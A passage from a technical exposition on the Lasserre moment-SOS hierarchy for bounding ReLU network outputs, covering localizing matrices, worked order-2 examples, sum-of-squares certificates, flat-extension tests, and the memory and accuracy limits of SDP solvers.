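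Order 2 also forces some entries of the matrix to be equal, beyond the equalities that come from symmetry. The entry in row $u^2$ and column $x_1^2$ and the entry in row $ux_1$ and column $ux_1$ both stand for $\mathbb{E}[u^2x_1^2]$, so they must be equal. A symmetric 10 by 10 matrix has 55 independent positions, but three variables have only 35 monomials of degree up to 4, which leaves 20 such equations. Order 1 has 10 positions and 10 monomials, so it has no such equations.

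### Localizing matrices and the full relaxation

For a constraint $g \ge 0$, the order-$d$ relaxation requires $\mathbb{E}[g\,q^2] \ge 0$ for every polynomial $q$ for which $g\,q^2$ has degree at most $2d$. I.e. the matrix with entries $\mathbb{E}[g\,p\,q]$, the localizing matrix of $g$, must be positive semidefinite. If $g$ is linear or quadratic, as in a ReLU network, order 1 leaves room only for constant $q$. The localizing matrix is then the single number $\mathbb{E}[g]$, and the condition is the one in the Shor relaxation. At order 2, $q$ can be any combination of $1, u, x_1, x_2$, and the localizing matrix is

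$$
\begin{pmatrix}
\mathbb{E}[g] & \mathbb{E}[gu] & \mathbb{E}[gx_1] & \mathbb{E}[gx_2]\\
\mathbb{E}[gu] & \mathbb{E}[gu^2] & \mathbb{E}[gux_1] & \mathbb{E}[gux_2]\\
\mathbb{E}[gx_1] & \mathbb{E}[gux_1] & \mathbb{E}[gx_1^2] & \mathbb{E}[gx_1x_2]\\
\mathbb{E}[gx_2] & \mathbb{E}[gux_2] & \mathbb{E}[gx_1x_2] & \mathbb{E}[gx_2^2]
\end{pmatrix}.
$$

For $g = x_2 - u$, the third diagonal entry is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2x_2] - \mathbb{E}[ux_1^2]$, which is linear in the unknown moments. All the other entries are also linear, so the problem remains an SDP.

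Equations are simpler to handle. If $h = 0$ on $K$, then $h\,p = 0$ on $K$ for any polynomial $p$, so the relaxation requires $\mathbb{E}[h\,p] = 0$ for every monomial $p$ such that $h\,p$ has degree at most $2d$. The equation $x_1(x_1 - u) = 0$ gives one linear condition at order 1 and ten at order 2, one for each monomial in the list above. Affine equations between layers need no separate conditions if they are substituted into the rest of the problem.

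Altogether, the relaxation of order $d$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\;\; & \mathbb{E}[c^\top y]\\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \mathbb{E}[1] = 1, \quad \text{the moment matrix of order } d \text{ is positive semidefinite},\\
& \text{the localizing matrix of every inequality is positive semidefinite},\\
& \mathbb{E}[h\,p] = 0 \text{ for every equation } h = 0 \text{ and every monomial } p \text{ of low enough degree}.
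\end{aligned}
$$

The moments of any single point of $K$ satisfy all of these conditions, so the optimum is never below $\gamma^*$. Dropping the moments of degree above $2d$ from a solution of order $d+1$, and keeping the corresponding blocks of the matrices, gives a solution of order $d$. Raising the order therefore never loosens the bound.

### Two identical neurons at order 2

In the example from the previous section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the objective is $x_1 - x_2$. The true maximum is 0, and the Shor relaxation gives $\tfrac12$. The order-2 relaxation gives exactly 0, which can be checked by hand.

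Start with the localizing matrix of $x_2 - u \ge 0$. Its diagonal entry for the test polynomial $x_1$ can't be negative, so $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2(x_2 - u)] \ge 0$. The equation $x_1^2 - ux_1 = 0$, multiplied by $x_2 - u$, allows us to replace $x_1^2$ with $ux_1$ inside this average. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1u(x_2 - u)] = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2(x_2-u)] \ge 0.$$

Next, take the localizing matrix of $x_1 \ge 0$ with the test polynomial $x_2 - u$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[x_1(x_2-u)^2] \ge 0$. Expanding the square gives

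$$(x_2 - u)^2 = x_2(x_2-u) - u(x_2 - u),$$

and the first term on the right is zero by the second neuron's equation, which the relaxation also imposes after multiplication by $x_1$. So

$$-\mathbb{E}[x_1u(x_2-u)] = \mathbb{E}[x_1(x_2-u)^2] \ge 0.$$

The same quantity is both at least 0 and at most 0, so it is 0, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2(x_2-u)] = 0$. This expectation is a diagonal entry of the localizing matrix of $x_2 - u$. If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the whole row containing that zero is zero, since otherwise a 2 by 2 principal submatrix would have a negative determinant. The entry of this row in the column for the constant 1 is $\mathbb{E}[x_1(x_2-u)]$, so it is also 0.

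Swapping the two neurons gives $\mathbb{E}[x_2(x_1 - u)] = 0$. Now expand the squared difference and replace $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]$ with $\mathbb{E}[x_1u]$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_2^2]$ with $\mathbb{E}[x_2u]$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1-x_2)^2] = \mathbb{E}[x_1u] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2] + \mathbb{E}[x_2u] = -\mathbb{E}[x_1(x_2-u)] - \mathbb{E}[x_2(x_1-u)] = 0.$$

Positive semidefiniteness again gives $\mathbb{E}[x_1-x_2]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[(x_1-x_2)^2]$, so the objective is 0 in every solution. This argument doesn't use the limits on $u$. The matrix that gave $\tfrac12$ at order 1 had $\mathbb{E}[x_1(x_2 - u)] = -\tfrac12$, so it isn't part of any order-2 solution.

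A similar argument shows that order 2 is exact for the two-layer example, where $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the objective is $y - \tfrac12u$. The difference $w = y - x$ is always 0 in the network, but order 1 doesn't enforce this. At order 2, localizing $w \ge 0$ with test polynomial $w$ gives $\mathbb{E}[w^3] \ge 0$. Localizing $x \ge 0$ with the same test polynomial gives $\mathbb{E}[xw^2] \ge 0$, and since $x = y - w$ and $yw = 0$, this means $-\mathbb{E}[w^3] \ge 0$. So $\mathbb{E}[w^3] = 0$. This is a diagonal entry of the localizing matrix for $w \ge 0$, which is positive semidefinite, so the rest of its row is also zero, including $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. Then $\mathbb{E}[w] = 0$, so $\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}[x]$, and the bound falls from about $0.71$ to the one-layer value of $\tfrac12$.

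### The same bound as an algebraic proof

Every SDP has a dual, a second SDP whose solutions bound the first. For the moment relaxation, a dual solution is an identity between polynomials:

$$\gamma - c^\top y \;=\; \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i + \sum_j \tau_j\, h_j.$$

The constraints are the inequalities $g_i \ge 0$ and the equations $h_j = 0$. The multipliers $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_i$ must be sums of squares, and the $\tau_j$ can be any polynomials. At order $d$, every term has degree at most $2d$.

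Such an identity proves the bound $\gamma$, because at any point of $K$ the $\sigma$ terms are non-negative and the $\tau$ terms vanish, so $\gamma - c^\top y \ge 0$. Anyone can check the proof by expanding both sides and comparing coefficients, without knowing how the identity was found. Applying $\mathbb{E}$ to both sides also shows that $\gamma$ is at least the objective value of every pseudo-moment solution. Under mild conditions, the smallest $\gamma$ with an identity of order $d$ equals the optimum of the moment relaxation.

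Lasserre's 2001 paper introduced the hierarchy. Parrilo's *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems* (2003) developed the algebraic side, drawing mostly on his 2000 dissertation. He used identities of this type to prove that systems of polynomial constraints have no solution. Ahmadi's *Sum of squares (SOS) techniques* (2013) also points to independent work by Nesterov and a paper by Shor.

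At order 1 with quadratic constraints, the multipliers $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$ are constants, as in DeepSDP and in the proof of the bound $\tfrac12$ for the identical neurons. At order 2 they can be quadratic polynomials. For the toy problem, that is enough to prove the true maximum of $-1$:

$$-1 - t = \tfrac13\big(t^2 + \tfrac72t + 4\big)(t^2 - 1) + \tfrac13(t+1)^2\big(1 - \tfrac32t - t^2\big).$$

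The first multiplier is a sum of squares because $t^2 + \tfrac72t + 4 = (t + \tfrac74)^2 + \tfrac{15}{16}$. The second multiplier contains the factor $(t+1)^2$ that ruled out the bad distribution at the start of this section.

The single neuron $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ with $u$ between $-5$ and 1, for which the first-order bound was $\tfrac98$, has an exact identity too:

$$1 - x = \tfrac16(1-x)^2(x^2+6) + x(1-x)^2 + \tfrac16x^2(x+5)(1-x).$$

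The first term is a sum of squares and the second is the constraint $x \ge 0$ times a square. In the third, the equation $x^2 = xu$ turns $x^2(x+5)(1-x)$ into $x^2(u+5)(1-u)$, which is the box constraint times a square. So this proves that $x \le 1$ at order 2.

| Example | True maximum | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem in $t$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $-1$ |
| One neuron, $u$ from $-5$ to $1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac98$ | $1$ |
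| Difference of two identical neurons | $0$ | $\tfrac12$ | $0$ |
| Two layers, $y - \tfrac12u$ | $\tfrac12$ | about $0.71$ | $\tfrac12$ |

These examples are tiny, and no fixed order can be exact for every network unless P = NP. The order-2 SDP has polynomial size, so if it were always exact, it would solve max-cut in polynomial time through Soltanalian's construction. The order-2 theorem of Azuma and colleagues covers certain networks with one hidden layer in which each undecided neuron shares inputs with at most one other. It also requires that a neuron's private inputs can switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are. The two identical neurons have no private inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply, although order 2 is exact for them.

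### How a computer finds sums of squares

The search for multipliers is an SDP because a polynomial of degree $2d$ is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $z^\top Qz$ for some positive semidefinite matrix $Q$, where $z$ lists the monomials of degree up to $d$. If $Q$ is positive semidefinite, factoring it gives the squares, and conversely any sum of squares yields such a $Q$. Parrilo illustrates this with the polynomial $2a^4 + 2a^3b - a^2b^2 + 5b^4$. With $z = (a^2, b^2, ab)$, matching coefficients fixes most of $Q$ but leaves one free number, because the monomial $a^2b^2$ is both $a^2 \cdot b^2$ and $(ab)^2$:

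$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -\lambda & 1\\ -\lambda & 5 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 2\lambda - 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the last diagonal entry is $-1$, so $Q$ isn't positive semidefinite and doesn't give a sum-of-squares decomposition. At $\lambda = 3$, $Q$ is positive semidefinite and gives the decomposition $\tfrac12(2a^2 - 3b^2 + ab)^2 + \tfrac12(b^2 + 3ab)^2$. An SDP solver searches for a $\lambda$ that makes $Q$ positive semidefinite. The freedom in $Q$ corresponds to the repeated entries in the moment matrix.

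A sum of squares is never negative, but some polynomials are never negative and still aren't sums of squares. Hilbert showed that the two notions coincide for polynomials in one variable, for quadratic polynomials and for polynomials of degree 4 in two variables, and in no other case. A standard counterexample, due to Motzkin, is

$$a^4b^2 + a^2b^4 + 1 - 3a^2b^2.$$

Motzkin's polynomial, $a^4b^2+a^2b^4+1-3a^2b^2$, is never negative, because the average of $a^4b^2$, $a^2b^4$ and $1$ is at least their geometric mean, $a^2b^2$. But if it were a sum of squares, the squared polynomials could contain only the monomials $1$, $ab$, $a^2b$ and $ab^2$. The term $a^2b^2$ could then come only from squaring $ab$, so its coefficient could not be negative. As a result, some tables of pseudo-moments pass every test $\mathbb{E}[q^2]\ge0$ and still assign a negative average to Motzkin's polynomial, which no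 real distribution could do.

The bound can also be exact even when no identity proves it exactly. For the two identical neurons, order 2 has an identity that proves $x_1 - x_2 \le \varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, but no identity of any order proves $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$. If one did, we could evaluate it at $u = x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 = s$ for a small positive $s$, where its left side, $x_2 - x_1$, is $-s$. All the inequalities hold at this point, so the terms with $\sigma$ multipliers are non-negative. The only equation that fails is $x_1(x_1-u) = 0$, whose left side is $s^2$. So $-s$ would have to be at least some polynomial in $s$ times $s^2$, which is false once $s$ is small enough. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the coefficients of the multipliers have to grow without limit, which makes the problem harder to solve numerically. Solvers stop at a preset accuracy in any case, so the identity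 they return holds only approximately, and it must be corrected or its error bounded before it counts as a proof.

### Why the bounds converge

Putinar's theorem, from 1993, is why the hierarchy works in general. If the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition, every polynomial that is strictly positive on $K$ has an identity of the above form, with sum-of-squares multipliers for the inequalities and arbitrary polynomial multipliers for the equations. The Archimedean condition is that the polynomial $N - \|z\|^2$ has such an identity for some number $N$, where $z$ now denotes the vector of all the variables. This identity is an algebraic proof that $K$ lies inside a ball.

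For any $\gamma > \gamma^*$, the polynomial $\gamma - c^\top y$ is strictly positive on $K$, so it has an identity of some finite degree, and the relaxation of the corresponding order gives a bound of at most $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ can be arbitrarily close to $\gamma^*$, the bounds converge to $\gamma^*$. The theorem doesn't specify which order is enough, and the later section on convergence rates addresses this.

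If $K$ is bounded, one can always meet the Archimedean condition by adding a redundant constraint $N - \|z\|^2 \ge 0$ with a large enough $N$, as both Magron and Wang and *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* recommend. For a ReLU network with a box of inputs, no extra constraint is necessary. The quadratic form of the box bounds each input, because

$$\underline{u}^2 + \overline{u}^2 - u^2 = (u - \underline{u} - \overline{u})^2 + 2(u - \underline{u})(\overline{u} - u),$$

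and the ReLU equation bounds each neuron's output by its input, because

$$v^2 - x^2 = (x - v)^2 - 2x(x-v).$$

Each $v$ is an affine function of the previous layer, so a bound on that layer's squares gives a bound on $v^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, whose two sides differ by a sum of squares. Repeating this layer by layer bounds every variable, and adding these bounds gives the Archimedean condition.

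Convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that any finite order is exact. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* cites a result that convergence is generically finite, meaning that some finite order is exact for almost all choices of the polynomials' coefficients. Network problems may be among the exceptions, because most coefficients in the ReLU conditions are fixed at 0, 1 or $-1$.

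### Certificates that multiply constraints together

In Putinar's identities, each inequality appears separately, multiplied by a sum of squares. Schmüdgen's theorem of 1991 also allows products of inequalities, such as $\sigma_{12}\,g_1g_2$, and requires only that $K$ be closed and bounded, with no Archimedean condition. There are $2^m$ possible products of $m$ inequalities, but a limit on the degree removes most of them.

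Products can make a large difference. Magron and Wang consider the polynomial $ab$ with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, whose minimum is 0. At order 1, the identity

$$ab + \tfrac18 = \tfrac12\big(a + b - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac12a(1-a) + \tfrac12b(1-b)$$

proves that $ab \ge -\tfrac18$. Higher orders get as close to 0 as one likes, but no identity of Putinar's form proves $ab \ge 0$ exactly, whatever its degree. At the corner $a = b = 0$ both sides would have to be 0, which forces every multiplier to vanish there. A sum of squares that vanishes at a point has no linear terms around it, so the only quadratic terms left on the right would come from $\sigma_0$ and from the multipliers of $1 - a$ and $1 - b$, if one writes the box that way. These terms form a sum of squares, while $ab$ is negative for $a = -b$. With products, the proof takes one step: multiply $a \ge 0$ by $b \ge 0$.

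DeepSDP's slope constraint is a disguised use of such products. For two neurons $i$ and $j$,

$$(x_i - x_j)(v_i - v_j) - (x_i-x_j)^2 = x_i(x_j - v_j) + x_j(x_i - v_i) - x_i(x_i-v_i) - x_j(x_j - v_j).$$

The last two terms are zero by the ReLU equations. The remaining terms are the output of one neuron times the slack of the other, plus the same with the roles swapped. So the slope constraint multiplies the linear inequalities of two different neurons, which is why it closed the gap for the identical neurons at order 1. A network with 300 neurons and 600 linear inequalities has 179,400 pairs of inequalities from different neurons, so using all of them takes a lot of computation, even though each pair adds only one linear condition on the order-1 matrix.

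Stengle's Positivstellensatz of 1974 drops the requirement that $K$ be bounded. To prove that a polynomial $f$ is positive on $K$, it allows a multiplier on the left as well:

$$p\,f = 1 + q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are both sums of products of inequalities with sum-of-squares multipliers, and the equations may contribute terms as before. At a point of $K$ the right side is at least 1 and $p$ is non-negative, so $f$ must be positive. In verification, $f$ is $\gamma - c^\top y$, and the product of the unknown $p$ with the unknown $\gamma$ isn't linear. One therefore fixes $\gamma$, asks whether an identity exists, and repeats with a different $\gamma$. Parrilo's relaxations search for Positivstellensatz identities of limited degree in this way.

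Krivine–Stengle certificates are a related family that uses products of the constraints multiplied by non-negative constants, without squares, so finding them means solving a linear program instead of an SDP. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* notes that each step of this hierarchy takes less computation, but that the hierarchy can't reach the exact optimum in finitely many steps when the variables are continuous.

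### Reading off the worst-case input

The bound alone doesn't show whether it is tight, but the optimal moment matrix sometimes does. At order 1, if this matrix has rank one, it comes from a single point, and that point is optimal, so the bound is tight. At higher orders, a more general test works even when the problem has several optimal points.

For constraints of degree at most 2, as in a ReLU network, the test compares the rank of the order-2 moment matrix with the rank of its top-left block, the order-1 matrix. If the ranks are equal, the relaxation is tight and the pseudo-moments are the moments of a real distribution on $K$. This distribution is supported on as many points as the rank, and every one of those points is optimal. The order-2 matrix is then called a flat extension of the order-1 matrix, because it extends the smaller matrix without raising its rank.

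This holds because, when the ranks are equal, the column for each quadratic monomial is a linear combination of the columns for 1 and the variables. Suppose the column for $u^2$ equals $\alpha$ times the column for 1 plus $\beta$ times the column for $u$. Then $\mathbb{E}[(u^2 - \alpha - \beta u)^2] = 0$, so under any distribution with these moments, $u$ must satisfy $u^2 = \alpha + \beta u$ with probability 1. Together, the equations for all quadratic monomials have finitely many solutions, and the localizing matrices ensure that these solutions satisfy the constraints.

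Take the network that computes $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. The maximum is 1, and both $u = 1$ and $u = -1$ reach it. One optimal solution of the order-2 relaxation is the moment table of the distribution with half its weight on each. Both matrices have rank 2, so the test succeeds, whereas a check for rank one would have failed. To recover the points, note that the column for $u^2$ equals the column for 1. Multiplying by $u$ therefore sends $1$ to $u$ and $u$ to $1$, which is the matrix

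$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 1 and $-1$.

Magron and Wang describe the general procedure, which works the same way. It factors the moment matrix and picks as many basis monomials as the rank. Then, for each variable, it finds the matrix that represents multiplication by that variable. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variable's values at the optimal points. The multiplication matrices share their eigenvectors, and the procedure separates these using a random combination of the matrices, which lets it match the values of different variables to the right points. In Magron and Wang's example, which minimizes a polynomial in two variables, the first order gives $-3$ and the second gives $-2$. The two order-2 blocks both have rank 3, which proves that $-2$ is the minimum.

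For a network, the extracted point contains an input $u$. If the maximum margin is positive, $u$ is a counterexample, and running the network on it confirms this without relying on the solver.

The test can fail even when the bound is tight. In the problem with two identical neurons, every $u$ between $-1$ and 1 is optimal. Interior-point solvers, the usual kind for SDPs, tend to return a solution of the highest possible rank, which here behaves like a distribution spread over the whole interval. On the set $K$, the order-1 monomials reduce to three independent functions ($1$, $u$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$) and the order-2 monomials to five, so the ranks are 3 and 5 and the test fails, although the bound of 0 is exact. With real solver output, determining the rank also requires choosing a threshold below which eigenvalues count as zero, since small eigenvalues rarely come out as exactly zero.

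## Why do the matrices become too large?

The second-order relaxation closed the gap in every example so far, but none of those examples had more than three variables. The number of monomials grows so quickly with the number of variables that a standard solver runs out of memory at a few dozen variables.

### Counting the monomials

Each monomial of degree at most $d$ in $n$ variables is a product of $d$ factors chosen, with repeats allowed, from the variables and the number 1, which is used when the degree is below $d$. There are $\binom{n+d}{d}$ such choices, so the order-$d$ moment matrix has that many rows. Its entries are the $\binom{n+2d}{2d}$ distinct moments of degree up to $2d$. For three variables at order 2, this gives the 10 rows and 35 moments of the earlier example. For large $n$, the order-2 matrix has about $n^2/2$ rows and $n^4/24$ distinct moments.

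The last row of the table below describes a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs (one per pixel of a 28 by 28 image) and 500 hidden neurons. The memory figures assume 8 bytes per entry (double precision). Using symmetry would halve them. The last column gives the size of the linear system that an interior-point solver solves in each iteration.

| Variables $n$ | Rows at order 2 | Moments | Moment matrix | Interior-point system |
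|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 35 KB | 8 MB |
| 30 | 496 | 46,376 | 2 MB | 17 GB |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 212 MB | 169 TB |
| 1,284 | 826,255 | about 114 billion | 5.5 TB | about 100 billion TB |

The localizing matrices add little to this. The classifier has 1,784 of them (two per neuron and one per pixel), each with 1,285 rows, and together they take about 24 GB. The matrices are much larger at order 3, where with 100 variables the moment matrix has 176,851 rows and there are 1.7 billion moments.

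The ReLU equations reduce the number of unknown moments, because $x_j^2 = x_jv_j$ expresses every moment that contains a squared neuron output through other moments. With 50 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, this only reduces the number from 4.60 million to 4.34 million. Even if every variable could only be 1 or $-1$, so that all squares dropped out, 100 variables would still have 4.09 million moments, according to the formula that Wang, Hu and Xia (2025) derive in *A Dual Riemannian Augmented Lagrangian Method for Low-Rank SDPs with Unit Diagonal*.

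### What an interior-point solver does

Interior-point methods are the standard way to solve small and medium SDPs accurately. They solve the moment problem and its dual together. Let $y$ be the list of unknown moments, $S$ the moment matrix built from them, and $X$ the matrix that encodes the sum of squares $\sigma_0$ in the dual (the matrix $Q$ of the previous section). The solver treats each localizing matrix and its multiplier as another pair of blocks like $S$ and $X$.

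At the optimum, $XS = 0$, so both matrices usually have zero eigenvalues. The solver stays away from that boundary by aiming for $XS = \mu I$ with a positive number $\mu$, which keeps all eigenvalues of both matrices positive. It then lowers $\mu$ toward zero, usually over a few dozen iterations. Each iteration linearizes the equations around the current point and solves for the changes in $X$, $S$ and $y$. Eliminating the changes in the two matrices leaves a linear system for the change $\Delta y$ in the moments, which Kočvara (2026) writes out in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*:

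$$H\,\Delta y = h, \qquad H_{ij} = \langle A_i,\; W A_j W\rangle, \qquad WSW = X.$$

Here $A_i$ has a 1 wherever moment $i$ appears in the moment matrix and 0 elsewhere. In the 10 by 10 example, the matrix for the moment $\mathbb{E}[u^2x_1^2]$ has three 1s. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The solver computes the scaling matrix $W$ from $X$ and $S$. Once it has $\Delta y$, it moves as far in that direction as it can while keeping $X$ and $S$ positive definite, then repeats the process.

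$H$ has one row and one column per moment. Its entries are mostly nonzero because $W$ is generally full and couples every moment to every other. This is why the system is usually the bottleneck. With 100 variables, the moment matrix has 5,151 rows and fits easily on a laptop, but $H$ has 4.6 million rows and would take roughly 170 terabytes. Factoring $H$ takes about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or about a year per iteration on a machine that does a trillion operations per second.

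*A Low-rank Augmented Lagrangian Method for Polyhedral–SDP and Moment-SOS Relaxations* (Hou, Tang and Toh, 2025) gives the work per iteration as on the order of $n^{6d}$ for $n$ variables at order $d$. At order 2 this is $n^{12}$, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the work by about 4,000. The linear system solved at each iteration takes 17 GB of memory at 30 variables, which a workstation can handle, and 800 GB at 50.

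### Why the first order still fits

By the same count, the first-order relaxation of the digit classifier should also be too large to solve. Its matrix has only 1,285 rows, but it contains 826,255 different moments, so a system with one row per moment would take 5.5 TB of memory.

The solver can avoid this by treating the entries of the matrix as the unknowns. The linear system then has one row for each linear condition on the matrix, instead of one for each moment. The first-order relaxation has three conditions per neuron, one per input and one that fixes the top-left entry. That makes 2,285 in total, so the system takes 42 MB. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues used off-the-shelf software to solve relaxations of networks with 500 hidden neurons this way.

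This doesn't work at order 2, because the same moment appears in several places in the matrix and each repeat adds a condition. With 100 variables, the moment matrix has 13,268,976 positions on or above the diagonal and 4,598,126 moments, so 8,670,850 conditions are needed to set repeated entries equal, almost twice the number of moments. Wang and colleagues found about the same ratio for variables restricted to 1 and $-1$, where one form has about $n^4/24$ conditions and the other about $n^4/12$. Both forms are therefore too large at order 2, although one of them is small at order 1.

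Adding too many constraints to the first-order relaxation removes this advantage. For a 300-neuron network, including all 179,400 products of inequalities from different neurons makes the linear system take up about 260 GB, even though the moment matrix stays the same size.

### Removing the decided neurons

Eliminating the decided neurons, as Azuma and colleagues do for one hidden layer, leaves only the inputs and the undecided neurons as variables. How much this shrinks the matrices depends on the number of inputs.

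For a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, the order-2 moment matrix over all 305 variables has 46,971 rows, and the interior-point system would take about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of memory. If the input box is small enough that only 25 neurons are undecided, 30 variables remain and the system takes 17 GB. So for networks with few inputs, eliminating decided neurons can make an otherwise impossible problem solvable. Over a larger box, the same network might have 100 undecided neurons, which would again make the problem too large to solve.

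Removing the decided neurons makes little difference for the digit classifier, because the 784 inputs remain. If 50 of the 500 neurons are undecided, 834 variables remain, and one moment matrix still takes almost a terabyte. With no undecided neurons, the inputs alone would give a matrix with 308,505 rows that takes 760 GB, although an SDP would then be unnecessary.

One could also try to reduce the number of input variables. If $k$ neurons in a single hidden layer are undecided, the output depends on the image only through $k+1$ numbers, namely the inputs to those neurons and one affine function that collects everything else. But the possible combinations of these numbers are hard to describe, because they form a projection of a 784-dimensional box. This projection can have 613,872 faces even with only two undecided neurons. Each face is a constraint, and leaving some out keeps the bound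 valid but loosens it.

In deeper networks, eliminating a neuron that is always on also makes the neurons in the next layer depend directly on its inputs, and so on more variables. This can spoil the sparsity that lets one split the variables into small cliques.

### Solvers that avoid the linear system

Several groups have developed solvers that never build $H$. Some are first-order methods, where "first-order" refers to their use of gradients, not to the order of the relaxation. A typical one alternates between adjusting the matrix to satisfy the linear conditions and replacing the result with the nearest positive semidefinite matrix. This second step computes all eigenvalues and sets the negative ones to zero, i.e. applies the ReLU to them. The eigenvalue computations take up most of the running time of cuADMM, a solver of this type that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). *Fast and Certifiable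 Trajectory Optimization* (2024) applies cuADMM to sparse moment relaxations in robot motion planning.

In *Factorization-free Orthogonal Projection onto the Positive Semidefinite Cone with Composite Polynomial Filtering*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) speed up this step by avoiding eigenvalues. They approximate the ReLU by a chain of low-degree polynomials and apply these to the whole matrix. This needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do best. In half precision (16 bits per number), 22 multiplications give a relative error of about $10^{-3}$. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, the step takes about 55 milliseconds in half precision and 400 milliseconds in single precision on an Nvidia B200. At order 2, 10,000 rows correspond to about 140 variables, so the method can easily handle the moment matrix of a small network. It can't handle the matrix with 826,255 rows, because it has to store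 the whole matrix.

Low-rank methods avoid storing the matrix by writing it as $RR^\top$, where $R$ has as many rows as the matrix but only a few columns, and optimizing over $R$. With ten columns, $R$ would take 66 MB for the digit classifier, compared with 5.5 TB for the full matrix. On other problems, *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that one such solver, cuLoRADS, solved certain SDPs with 170 million rows within minutes, and *cuHALLaR* (Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2025) handles a graph problem with 8.4 million vertices.

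These numbers don't carry over to moment relaxations, because the difficulty also depends on how many equations the matrix must satisfy. The digit classifier's order-2 matrix is 200 times smaller than the largest one for cuLoRADS, but it has 227 billion equations between repeated entries. Low-rank methods work best with far fewer equations.

Hou and colleagues designed their solver, RiNNAL-POP, around this difficulty. It enforces the equations between repeated entries by averaging all the entries that stand for the same monomial, which takes one pass through the matrix and doesn't require solving a linear system. It alternates between optimizing $R$ and taking one step on the full matrix, which corrects the number of columns in $R$ and helps the solver escape points that are only locally optimal. In their experiments, it solved second-order relaxations with up to 80 variables, or about 3,300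 rows, to a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ within an hour. The linear system in an interior-point method would take about 30 TB of memory for 80 variables. RiNNAL-POP was between 2 and 278 times faster than SDPNAL+, an established large-scale solver, depending on the type of problem.

Most of those relaxations, though, keep the order-2 moment matrix of the moment-SOS hierarchy but replace its localizing matrices with linear conditions, such as requiring the entries to be non-negative when all the variables are. The largest problem for which Hou and colleagues tabulate the full second-order relaxation is minimizing a quadratic function of 21 non-negative variables that add up to 1.

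| Relaxation (21 variables) | Solver | Gap to the true minimum | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 with non-negative entries and products of constraints | RiNNAL-POP | 0.562% | 0.3 s |
| Order 2, standard moment-SOS | RiNNAL-POP | 1.049% | 1,875 s |
| Order 2, standard moment-SOS | GloptiPoly (interior-point) | 1.046% | 6,394 s |
| Order 2 with non-negative entries added | RiNNAL-POP | 0.000% | 246 s |

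The strengthened first-order relaxation gave a better bound than the standard second-order one and ran about 6,000 times faster. One instance without any ReLUs is weak evidence about networks, but it suggests adding products of constraints before raising the order.

ManiDSDP, the solver of Wang and colleagues, is more accurate but more specialized. On random problems whose variables each equal 1 or $-1$, its errors drop far below $10^{-8}$, typically within a few tens of outer iterations. It needs every diagonal entry of the moment matrix to equal 1, which is true for these variables because their squares are 1. It isn't true for a ReLU network, where the square of a neuron's output varies with the input, so the method would need changes before it could bound a network.

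### Why accuracy matters

A certificate is a claim about every input, and the number that an SDP solver returns is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the underlying solution satisfies its constraints exactly. In many other applications of SDPs, three correct digits are enough. Kang and colleagues note that first-order solvers usually stop once their errors fall below a threshold between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$.

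A slightly wrong solution on the moment side may not give a valid upper bound, since its objective value may lie below the true maximum. On the sum-of-squares side, one can correct the bound. Suppose that all variables lie between $-1$ and $1$ on the allowed set and that the two sides of the solver's identity differ by a small polynomial $r$. Every monomial is then at most $1$ in absolute value, so $|r|$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Adding this sum to $\gamma$ gives a valid bound.

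With 100 variables, $r$ can have 4.6 million coefficients. If these form a vector of length $\varepsilon$, their absolute values add up to at most $2{,}144\,\varepsilon$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound therefore loosens by at most 0.002 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, 0.21 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, and 21 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$. A multiplier matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue $-\delta$ needs a similar correction, of up to $5{,}151\,\delta$ for the main block.

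For comparison, on the images that Raghunathan and colleagues could not certify, the correct class led by 1.2 on average after the attack. The corrections given here are worst cases, and actual ones may be much smaller. But at $10^{-2}$, the correction could easily cancel the second order's entire gain over the first.

Interior-point solvers can also return inaccurate bounds. Kočvara ran two common ones, CSDP and MOSEK, on problems with one or two variables but high relaxation orders, for which the exact values of the relaxations are known or conjectured. One problem is to minimize $1 - x^2$ subject to $(1-x^2)^3 \ge 0$. At order 11 the exact bound is $-0.0101$, but CSDP and MOSEK both returned about $-0.015$. As the order increased, their values improved smoothly, at roughly half the correct rate on a logarithmic scale, so the error was not visible from the curve. Some solvers still ended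 with a message that they had found the optimum.

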